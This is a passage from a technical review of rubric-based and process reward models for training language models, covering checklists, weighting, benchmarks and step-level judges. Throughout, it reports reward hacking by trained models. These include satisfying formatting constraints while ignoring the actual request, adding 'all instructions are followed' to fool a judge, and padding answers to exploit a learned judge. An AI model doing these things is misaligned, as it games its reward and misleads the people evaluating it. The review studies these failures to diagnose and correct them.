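Each item should state only one requirement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which the model that scored answers during training gave credit for an item but none of three stronger models did. In 32.9% of these cases, the item had two requirements and the answer met only one.

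The request also leaves some requirements unstated. Three short paragraphs about anything could satisfy the four conditions in the antibiotics example, so the list needs a fifth item for the explanation itself. To find such omissions, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, sampled answers of varying quality to each request and had a language model list the ways an answer could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred these lists 56% of the time and lists written from the request alone 38% of the time.

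The next step is to sort the items by whether a program or a judge can check them. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls a constraint hard if a rule can verify it and soft if it takes judgement. A program can count paragraphs and words, while "no jargon" needs a judge, usually a language model that reads the answer and the item. "Cite two sources" needs both, because a program can count references but can't tell whether they support the text. In Viswanathan and colleagues' pipeline, a model writes a checking program only if it is highly confident that code can decide the item exactly.

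Judging takes the most compute. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for every item, which took about four days on eight H100 processors for 130,000 instructions. Using five scores per item took 40 hours and kept much of the benefit. Judging all the items in one call would take even less compute, but *HIPO* (2026) warns that the verdicts then tend to influence one another.

The list should contain no duplicates or contradictions. Including both "keep it brief" and "under 200 words" would count length twice, and no answer can pass two items that contradict each other. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, keep a dictionary of constraint types that conflict. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, has a strong model attempt each prompt four times and drops the prompt if every attempt fails, which also catches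 conflicts nobody anticipated. If an instruction has one rule for children and another for adults, *LsrIF* (2026) leaves the rule that doesn't apply out of the reward.

Finally, the trainer sets weights and decides which items are compulsory. For the example, the list might be:

| Item | Checked by | Weight | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why antibiotics don't cure a cold | Judge | 4 | Yes |
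| Has three paragraphs | Program | 1 | No |
| Has fewer than 200 words | Program | 1 | No |
| Cites two sources | Program and judge | 1 | No |
| Contains no jargon | Judge | 1 | No |

### Combining the results

Suppose answer A has three paragraphs, 150 words and two sources, but only advises patients to rest and never gives the explanation. Answer B explains clearly that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act on bacteria. It cites two sources and avoids jargon, but it has four paragraphs and 230 words.

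| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction: 1 if every item passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Plain average | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 | A |
| Weighted average | 4/8 = 0.5 | 6/8 = 0.75 | B |
| Plain average, but 0 if a compulsory item fails | 0 | 0.6 | B |

If these two answers were the whole group, GRPO would give the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the gap. The plain average would therefore train the policy to leave out the explanation. With the weighted average, the result depends on the explanation's weight. The answers tie at a weight of 2, and answer A wins at any lower weight. If the text had to fit on a 200-word leaflet, the trainer would also make the length compulsory, and both answers would score 0.

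In larger groups, easy items can outweigh a hard one. Suppose each attempt has an 80% chance of passing each of four formatting items and a 5% chance of passing a fifth item, and the results are independent. An item with pass rate $p$ adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number of items passed, so the four easy items add 0.64 and the hard one about 0.05. Under a plain average, formatting accounts for 93% of the variation in reward. Giving the hard item four times the weight of each other item raises its share from 7% to 54%. Under conjunction, where an attempt must pass all five items, only 2% of attempts get any reward, and a group of 16 has a 28% chance of containing a success.

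*ScopeIF* (2026) gives partial credit based on how close an answer comes to meeting a constraint. If two answers exceed a word limit, one with 230 words would earn more than one with 400. The combined credit for near misses is always less than the credit for satisfying one constraint, so an answer that satisfies $m$ of $n$ constraints gets a reward of at least $m/n$ and less than $(m+1)/n$.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared three rules in training. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a rubric for each prompt and tested it on more than 1,600 conversations with expert-written rubrics. An answer counted as correct only if it satisfied every item in its rubric.

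| Reward | Single-turn requests | Multi-turn conversations | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fraction of items passed | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The test uses the same all-or-nothing rule, and He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. Training with the fractional reward left the model far worse than no training on single-turn requests but gave the best result on multi-turn conversations. No simple account of the rules explains this pattern. The paper also reports an average of 55.7% for the mixed reward, although that reward's three scores average 52.8%, so at least one printed figure is wrong.

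*Rufus-Air* also requires every item to pass. Its single-turn prompts have two to six constraints each, and its multi-turn conversations have 2.7 items on average. The model's score on the AdvancedIF test rose from 45.5% to 62.9% after 90 training steps, though the recipe includes no run with a different pass rule for comparison. An all-or-nothing reward is practical only if some attempts succeed. *VerIF* (2025) suggests that they often do on simple constraints, since two models' scores on a standard test rose by more than 20% with 64 attempts per prompt instead of one.

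### Transfer to unseen constraints

IFEval, a test published in 2023, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. A short Python function checks each type. By 2025, models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types, so they wrote 58 new ones for a benchmark called IFBench, including one that requires twice as many statements as questions in the response. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

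To see whether training could produce a more general skill, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with the IFEval types. They attached several constraints to each of roughly 60,000 to 100,000 ordinary prompts and trained with GRPO on a weighted sum of the checks. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model went from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. None of the IFBench types had appeared in training, so the IFBench gain shows transfer. The transfer was uneven, with scores rising from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about words but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on those about counting.

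Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with fewer, even though the tests never combine more than three. For the numbers in constraints, such as sentence limits, training on a wider range than the test used worked at least as well as training on the same range. Training on a range that didn't overlap with the test's worked worse, so the model had partly learned particular values.

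IFBench constraints are new, but a short program can check them, as it can the training constraints. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested how far skill at following such constraints extends to other kinds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train, their own set of document-writing tasks. A LIFT-Train constraint usually applies to one section of the document. Many specify what the section must say, and a judge checks whether it does.

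| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each training set produced a large gain only on tests that resembled it. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither, IFTrain lowered the scores slightly and LIFT-Train raised them by less than a point. Adding content items did not create a general ability to follow instructions. The larger AdvancedIF gain in *Rufus-Air* came from a different model and a broader training mixture, which included 13,000 conversations that another model designed to make assistants fail.

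### Meeting the constraints and ignoring the request

Pyatkin and colleagues gave one of their trained models a word problem about the best price for potted flowers. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords such as "shoulder" and "interview", and at least six highlighted passages. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never attempted the word problem, whose solution the reward did not score.

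*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on constraints raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, rated from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Frontier models have the same weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a good explanation when it received only the request, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and IFBench gave it full marks. High scores on such tests are therefore poor evidence that a model follows instructions well.

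Training with the constraint reward alone lowered the Tulu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, from 33.5% to 21.3%. To remedy this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model. Answers that met the constraints gained 1 point if the reward model rated them highly and lost 0.5 if it rated them poorly. The model trained this way scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval but only 30% on IFBench, so most of the transfer to new constraints disappeared. The two runs also differed in other settings, which may explain part of the loss.

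Yoon and colleagues start instead from the probability of an answer $y$ given a request $x$ and constraints $c$:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\, p(y \mid x).$$

A constraint checker covers the first factor, whether the answer meets the constraints. It omits the second, how likely the answer would be as a response to the request alone. Their method, CALIF, estimates the second factor as $\ell$, the average log-probability per token that the model, as it was before this training, assigns to the answer when it sees only the request. Rewarding a high $\ell$ directly led to repeated phrases, which are easy to predict. CALIF therefore uses two answers from the original model as reference points. The answer it wrote with the constraints gives a lower limit $\ell_0$, and the one it wrote without them gives an upper limit $\ell_1$. With $r$ as the fraction of constraints met, the reward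 in the usual case, where $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, is

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

An answer between the limits that meets no constraint gets 0. CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.6%. This gain is less than half of the gain from the plain reward, though some of the plain reward's gain came from answers with little content. Average quality was 4.59 out of 10, only slightly above the models' starting score of 4.51, as one would expect from a method that uses their own answers as the standard.

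LIFT-Train addresses this problem by including content requirements in the list of constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues trained on IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum. Answers did not shrink this way when they trained on LIFT-Train, or on a version of it that used IFTrain's prompt format. The content requirements are therefore the most likely reason for the difference, although the topics still differed.

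### Checklists and rubrics for open-ended answers

Content items need a judge. Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether a judge with a checklist gives a better signal than one overall score, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They sampled two answers to each prompt, scored both and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without sampling new ones during training. They compared checklist scores with scores from two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the same judge without a checklist.

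| Source of the scores | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

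The checklist was the only source that never lowered a score, but its gain on IFEval was negligible under strict scoring. Skywork did better than the checklist on the last two tests, which measure general conversation. The paper's title therefore holds for following detailed instructions, but not for every kind of quality. Both reward models predicted better than the checklist which of two answers people prefer in ordinary chat, so accuracy on that task is a poor guide to how useful a signal will be in training.

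Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics directly as rewards in GRPO, mainly for medical and scientific questions. For each question, a strong model wrote 7 to 20 items from a reference answer and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers tried a weighted average, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one grade from 1 to 10, and this worked better overall. A separate experiment with about 3,500 training prompts and 1,000 test conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, shows where the gains came from:

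| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Grade with a rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Grade with a rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Grade with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points and the rubric alone 8.1, while the two together added 12.0. Much of a rubric's value thus seems to come from showing the judge what a good answer contains, which a reference answer also does. The choice of weights mattered little. The result was 37.2% with the full rubric, 38.8% without the labels and 34.9% with only the essential items.

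GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the measured improvement may reflect its mistakes. Those mistakes are a less likely explanation for the gains of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

### Vague items and missing ones

Mahmoud and colleagues show how serious a judge's mistakes can be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the policy's newly earned credit at the start and 65% by the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

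Vague wording makes these mistakes more likely. In 21.1% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge accepted text on the right topic in place of the specific claim. In the antibiotics example, a lenient judge might pass any paragraph that mentions antibiotics and colds. Two narrower items, that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't act on viruses, make this less likely. "No jargon" is harder to define precisely, but a trainer could list the terms to avoid and have a program search for them.

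A model's answers can also mislead the judge. The model trained by He and colleagues added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. They also added an item forbidding such remarks to every rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a maximum-weight item to every checklist that requires addressing the request directly.

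Even a perfect judge would not fix a rubric with missing items. In the medical run with the stronger judge, three frontier models given the rubric rated the trained policy's answers better on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models rated the untrained policy's answers better on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubric is a likely cause. Items that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, and items about errors or unwanted content held only 8.6%. Errors and unwanted content are harder to cover than required facts, because nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement an answer might add.

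The *Rufus-Air* team saw a similar effect when they included optional items, about ten per prompt. The model wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many items as possible. When the team used only the necessary items, its answers became shorter during training. This seems to conflict with the result that broader rubrics beat essential items alone, but HealthBench puts 76.1% of its weight on what an answer contains, so it may favour long answers too.

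### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed list also becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every attempt in a group passes an item, the item no longer affects the advantages. *RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write video scripts, found that more of the original items reached that point as training went on. From each of three checkpoints, it continued training once with the old rubric and once with a revised one. After 20 steps, the revised rubric gave better scripts in all three comparisons.

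New rubric items can also target faults that appear only during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) finds these faults by comparing the policy's current attempts with one another. In a demonstration on one prompt, which asked for a survey paper, the policy began to include irrelevant Python code. The original rubric had no item against this, but the evolving rubric gained a penalty for code, and the behaviour became less common.

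*EvoRubric* (2026) compared three kinds of rubrics for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The HealthBench score was 38.89 with fixed rubrics written by a model, 41.83 with fixed rubrics written by experts, and 44.64 with expert rubrics that evolved during training. Having experts write the initial rubrics raised the score about as much as revising them during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) focuses on the initial list, repairing faulty items before any training.

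A model that rewrites the items may drift away from the original request, so *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the initial requirements while it rewords and reweights the items. Revision also makes rewards from different points in training no longer comparable, because a falling average can mean that the policy got worse or that the list got stricter. *EvoRubric* therefore plots its learning curves with the fixed initial rubric.

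## Using a model to judge steps that no program can check

In the ticket problem, a model has to decide whether the £5 booking fee applies once or to each of the four tickets. If it charges the fee on every ticket, it can write `12 + 5 = 17` and `4 * 17 = 68`, which are both correct, and still get the wrong total. An arithmetic checker can't find the mistake, because it is in a sentence about what the fee means. A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score such sentences. It takes the problem and the solution so far as input and gives the probability that each step is correct.

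### From a solution to a set of scores

The trainer first has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) splits solutions at blank lines. This is easy to automate, but the size of a step then depends on how the policy formats its output, and a paragraph with three good inferences and one bad one gets a single score.

Training a PRM requires solutions with a label $y_i$ for every step, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. If $r_i$ is the probability that the PRM gives to "correct" at step $i$ of $k$, the usual loss is

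$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big( y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \big).$$

Some uses, such as picking the best of several solutions, need one score for each whole solution. If a PRM gives the three steps of the faulty ticket solution 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.2, the product is 0.16 and the last score is 0.9. The last score is a sensible summary only if the PRM lowers it for errors in earlier steps, which depends on how the labels treat a valid calculation that rests on a false premise. The product penalises length. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, and 20 give 0.36. A sum rewards length, and in Gernitis's experiment it led the policy to write ever longer solutions.

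### Labels from people and from sampled continuations

The earliest step labels came from human annotators, who marked the individual steps of model-written solutions for Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). Human annotation is slow and expensive, and annotators often disagree. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that 30% of the solutions annotated for ProcessBench, a test of error detection in maths, were discarded because agreement was too low.

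Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaces the annotators with sampling. From the end of a step, a model writes $n$ continuations, and the label is the share that reach the known answer $a^*$:

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a^*).$$

Singh and colleagues use the same kind of estimate directly as a reward. Math-Shepherd uses it to label training data, so a PRM can later score new solutions without sampling.

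In the ticket problem, 6 of 8 continuations might reach £53 after the sentence "the fee applies once", and 2 of 8 after "the fee applies to each ticket", giving labels of 0.75 and 0.25. Each label has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, or 0.15, so the difference is fairly clear. Smaller differences are easier to miss. If the true success rates after two steps are 50% and 30%, and each step gets eight continuations, the better step will score no higher than the worse one 28% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at a success rate of 50% requires 100 continuations per step.

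Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Kamoi and colleagues list two existing PRMs that used eight continuations per step. For a solution of ten steps with 50 tokens each, sampling eight continuations after each of the first nine steps takes 18,000 tokens, 36 times the length of the solution. The ratio grows with the number of steps, so a 10,000-token solution with 100 steps would need nearly 4 million tokens.

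A second kind of error remains however many samples are taken, because the estimate measures how often a particular model succeeds from that point, not whether the step is right. A model may misread the fee and later correct the mistake, or it may follow a sound step on a hard problem and still fail. Some trainers turn the share of successes into a yes-or-no label. Suppose the rule is that at least one success in eight samples makes a step "correct". If the model succeeds 10% of the time from a step, that step is labeled "correct" 57% of the time and "incorrect" 43% of the time, whether or not it is sound.

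Where worked solutions exist, a model can compare steps with them instead. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2026), in *SPARE*, have a language model match each step to the relevant parts of a reference solution, explain the match and label the step in one pass. The method performs about as well as labelling by tree search, a more elaborate form of sampling, and uses 2.3 times fewer tokens. However, when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on pairs of better and worse solutions, choosing the pairs by step labels as well as final answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 69.0% to 69.8% on GSM8K and from 23.1% to 23.4% on MATH.

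### Step scores from outcomes alone

A PRM can also be trained without step labels. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Cui and colleagues train one during reinforcement learning from the same right-or-wrong verdicts that the policy gets. Their method is called PRIME, a name it shares with an unrelated benchmark.

The idea, which *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) sets out, is to define the score of a whole answer $y$ through two language models. One is a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, $\pi_\phi$, learns to make the following quantity high for right answers and low for wrong ones:

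$$R(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Each term is that token's reward, and a step's reward is the sum over its tokens. If the reference model gives the word "each" a probability of 0.4 and the trained model gives it 0.1, the word's reward is $\log(0.1/0.4)$, or −1.39. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Cui and colleagues add these rewards to the ordinary outcome reward and update the judge, $\pi_\phi$, on every batch, so it keeps learning from the policy's current writing.

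These scores spread the information in the verdicts, together with what the model learned in pretraining, over the tokens. They add no new evidence about the task, but a good division of credit can speed up learning. Continuation sampling does add evidence, because every continuation gets a fresh verdict. Surprisingly, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding Math-Shepherd's labels to an implicit PRM brought no further improvement. The noise in those labels may have offset their extra information.

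Cui and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1% on reasoning tests over a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so the figure includes any gain that outcome rewards alone would have produced. Figures in *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allow a rough comparison. On three maths tests, the model from Cui and colleagues averaged 48.2%, and a model trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with plain GRPO averaged 48.0%. The training data differed, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it gives no sign of a large benefit from the step scores.

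### Labels from formal tools

Kamoi and colleagues train a judge with accurate labels from problems where a program can check every step, then use it to judge steps that no program can check. To get the labels, they have a model write solutions in formal notation and check them with either Z3, which decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, or the proof assistant Isabelle.

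For Z3, the model writes each step as a set of premises and a conclusion. Z3 adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and checks whether they can all be true at once. If they can't, the step is valid. Suppose the original premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. A model first derives B from A and "A implies B", which passes. It then derives C from B and "A implies B". C follows from the original premises but not from the two statements cited, so this step fails. It would probably have passed a continuation estimate, since the final answer is right.

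The training set has 40,000 steps, half labelled correct and half labelled incorrect, and building it took one model call per solution. Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on it and tested them as judges of reasoning in ordinary language. One test was ProcessBench, scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the other test, the judge picked the solution it rated best out of seven.

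| Judge | ProcessBench | Best of seven, logic | Best of seven, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67.4 | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, formal labels | 77.3 | 50.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 75.9 | 54.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, formal labels | 85.8 | 56.6% | 66.2% |

Judges that learned to spot formal errors also became clearly better at spotting errors in ordinary text, but a ten-point improvement in detection led to only one or two more correct choices in a hundred. The judges also became stricter than most readers would want. One marked down a solution for rounding 5.444 to 5.44 in an intermediate step where the difference did not matter. Kamoi and colleagues did not use their judges as rewards in reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how such strictness would affect a policy.

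### Probing the model's own belief

*GRPO-VPS*, a paper at ICLR 2026, cuts the reasoning into segments, appends the correct answer after each one and measures the probability that the policy assigns to it. This requires neither a judge nor continuations. If the probability of "£53" rises from 0.10 at the start to 0.40 after the model settles the question of the fee, and to 0.95 after the multiplication, the two segments made progress of 0.30 and 0.55. The method uses these values to adjust the credit that GRPO would otherwise spread evenly.

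The probability is exact, so it has no sampling error, and reading it takes far less computation than writing eight continuations. Accuracy rose by up to 2.6 points over GRPO on maths and 2.4 on general questions, and reasoning became up to 13.7% and 4% shorter, respectively. Shorter reasoning is plausible because a segment that repeats known facts makes no progress.

The name stands for "verifiable process supervision", a phrase Kim and colleagues also use for their chess checks, but here only the final answer is verified. A false statement counts as progress if it pushes the model towards £53. The probe also has little to measure when the model settles on its answer without using the working, which Yu and colleagues found happened in many of their puzzles.

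### The case against learned judges

DeepSeek abandoned PRMs while developing R1, its 2025 reasoning model. One reason, for which Fan and colleagues cite the R1 report, is reward hacking: a policy trained on a learned reward tends to exploit it, earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The methods above have two further weaknesses. Blank lines are a crude way to define a step, and labels for general reasoning remain either expensive or noisy.

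Later experiments confirmed the worry about hacking. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the product of a PRM's step scores as its only reward. The PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The model scored 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO. High-scoring wrong answers tended to be longer and have more steps than other wrong answers, and certain stock words kept recurring in them.

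The same experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model did not show this damage. The PRM-only reward gave 92.0% on GSM8K, and outcome rewards gave 92.3%. The two model sizes were also trained with different settings, such as the length limit and the use of LoRA, so the reason is unclear.

### Letting the outcome limit the judge

A trainer can reduce the danger by restricting when the judge counts. VeriGate, the method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses the judge only in all-fail groups. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it applies ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If every answer is wrong, it gives each step $j$ of answer $i$ the sum of the PRM's scores from that step onwards,

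$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps, and computes each step's advantage by comparing its sum with those of all the steps in the group. Before training, 45.6% of the MATH problems produced all-fail groups for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the judge had plenty to do.

The variants of this model make it possible to see which part of the design mattered. The averages cover six maths tests.

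| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome rewards, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Outcome rewards, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of the judge's scores, always on | 10.0% |
| Product of the judge's scores, all-fail groups only | 26.7% |
| Sums of later step scores, always on | 21.7% |
| Each step's own score, all-fail groups only | 25.3% |
| Sums of later step scores, all-fail groups only (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

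Most of the benefit comes from restricting the judge. With that restriction, even the product of the scores is safe to use, and step-level credit adds about one more point. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% for the small model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative gains. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the larger model went from two correct answers to three, a relative gain of 50%.

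VeriGate also relies on the PRM to judge all-fail groups, which come from the problems hardest for the policy, and the PRM is less reliable on harder problems. Its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions scored poorly. A second PRM gave VeriGate's solutions an average score of 0.14, against 0.03 for solutions from the model trained on PRM scores alone, which suggests better reasoning. But only 1.6% and 1.7% of the answers were right, so on these problems higher-scoring steps had not led to more correct answers.

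Fan and colleagues restrict the judge in the opposite way. Their method, which first appeared under the title *Posterior-GRPO*, applies to programming. Each answer has a reasoning part and a program, and a learned judge gives the reasoning as a whole a score $R_{\text{proc}}$ between 0 and 1. The score counts only if the program passes every test:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}(R_{\text{out}} = 1)\, R_{\text{proc}}.$$

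The judge's training data came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote reasoning for coding problems, then an improved version and a version with a planted fault, such as a false claim or a missing link. The judge learned to tell which of two versions was better.

Without the condition, training can make a failing program more likely. For example, in a group of four programs, one might pass with a reasoning score of 0.3 while three fail with reasoning scores of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1. Ignoring the format term, simple addition gives rewards of 1.3, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.61. The passing program still ranks first, but the failing program with the 0.95 reasoning score is also above the mean, so it becomes more likely. With the condition, all three failures get 0 and become less likely. When Fan and colleagues tried simple addition, the judge's score rose to nearly 1.0 within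 50 training steps while performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, stagnated. Weighting the judge's score by the fraction of tests passed worked better than simple addition but worse than the strict condition.

| Model and tests | Outcome rewards | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, average over code tests | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 32.5% | 36.1% |
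| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average over maths tests | 48.0% | 51.5% |

The coding model also used 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the outcome-only model. These gains are larger than the judge's accuracy would suggest. On 219 pairs of good and bad reasoning about code, it chose the better one 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The judge may help because it separates answers in groups where every program passes. Those groups would otherwise give no update, and even a poor choice there leads to a correct program. This method doesn't help with groups where every program fails, and VeriGate doesn't help with groups where every answer is right, but a trainer could use both.

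Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, improve the judge's scores instead of restricting their use. An ordinary judge model writes a grade, and the grade discards its uncertainty. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to grade 14 and 0.4 to grade 18, it writes 14. For another attempt, with 0.6 on 14 and 0.4 on 10, it also writes 14. Kwok and colleagues take the average over the probabilities, which gives 15.6 and 12.4. They also use several criteria, evaluate the attempt repeatedly on each, and average the results:

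$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{g} g\,P_j(g).$$

Here $N$ is the total number of evaluations, counting every repetition of every criterion, and $P_j(g)$ is the probability the judge assigns to grade $g$ in evaluation $j$. On pairs of terminal-agent episodes, the ordinary judge gave both episodes the same grade 27% of the time. The successful episode scored higher in 73.1% of pairs. Using 20 grade levels raised this share to 77.5%, and combining three criteria raised it to 78.3%.

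Using this judge's score as the reward made training on robot tasks about 1.8 times as sample-efficient as using a sparse reward. The factor was about 1.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH, or roughly 9% fewer episodes. The verifier for MATH is already accurate and the model often succeeds, so a finer score adds little.

All the language models trained in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Fan and colleagues limited outputs to 4,000 tokens. The results therefore answer DeepSeek's objection only for small models and short solutions. R1 has hundreds of billions of parameters and writes much longer chains of thought. In a longer chain, the judge has more steps it could grade incorrectly, and the policy has more opportunities to exploit the judge.

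### A judge that can overrule a right answer

VeriGate and *ReCode* treat a correct outcome as beyond dispute. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *PRIME*, a benchmark for verifiers that shares its name with the training method from Cui and colleagues. When people examined answers to 2,500 science and engineering questions, they found that 17% of the answers had a correct result but a flawed derivation. In one illustration, a solution uses the formula for a circle's circumference, $2\pi r$, to find its area, and gets the correct answer, $4\pi$, only because the radius is 2.

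The benchmark contains 2,530 solutions to university-level problems. To make it difficult, Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which the model GPT-OSS-120B gave conflicting verdicts in eight attempts to verify them. Eighteen experts then labelled each solution's final answer and derivation. A verifier should approve a solution only if both are right.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies with this rule. GPT-OSS-120B judged each solution, and the reward was 1 only if the model approved both the result and the derivation. In the comparison runs, the same model judged only the result.

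| Test of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | Result only | Result and derivation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.6% | 30.7% |
| Beyond-AIME | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Average of seven tests | 43.2% | 47.1% |

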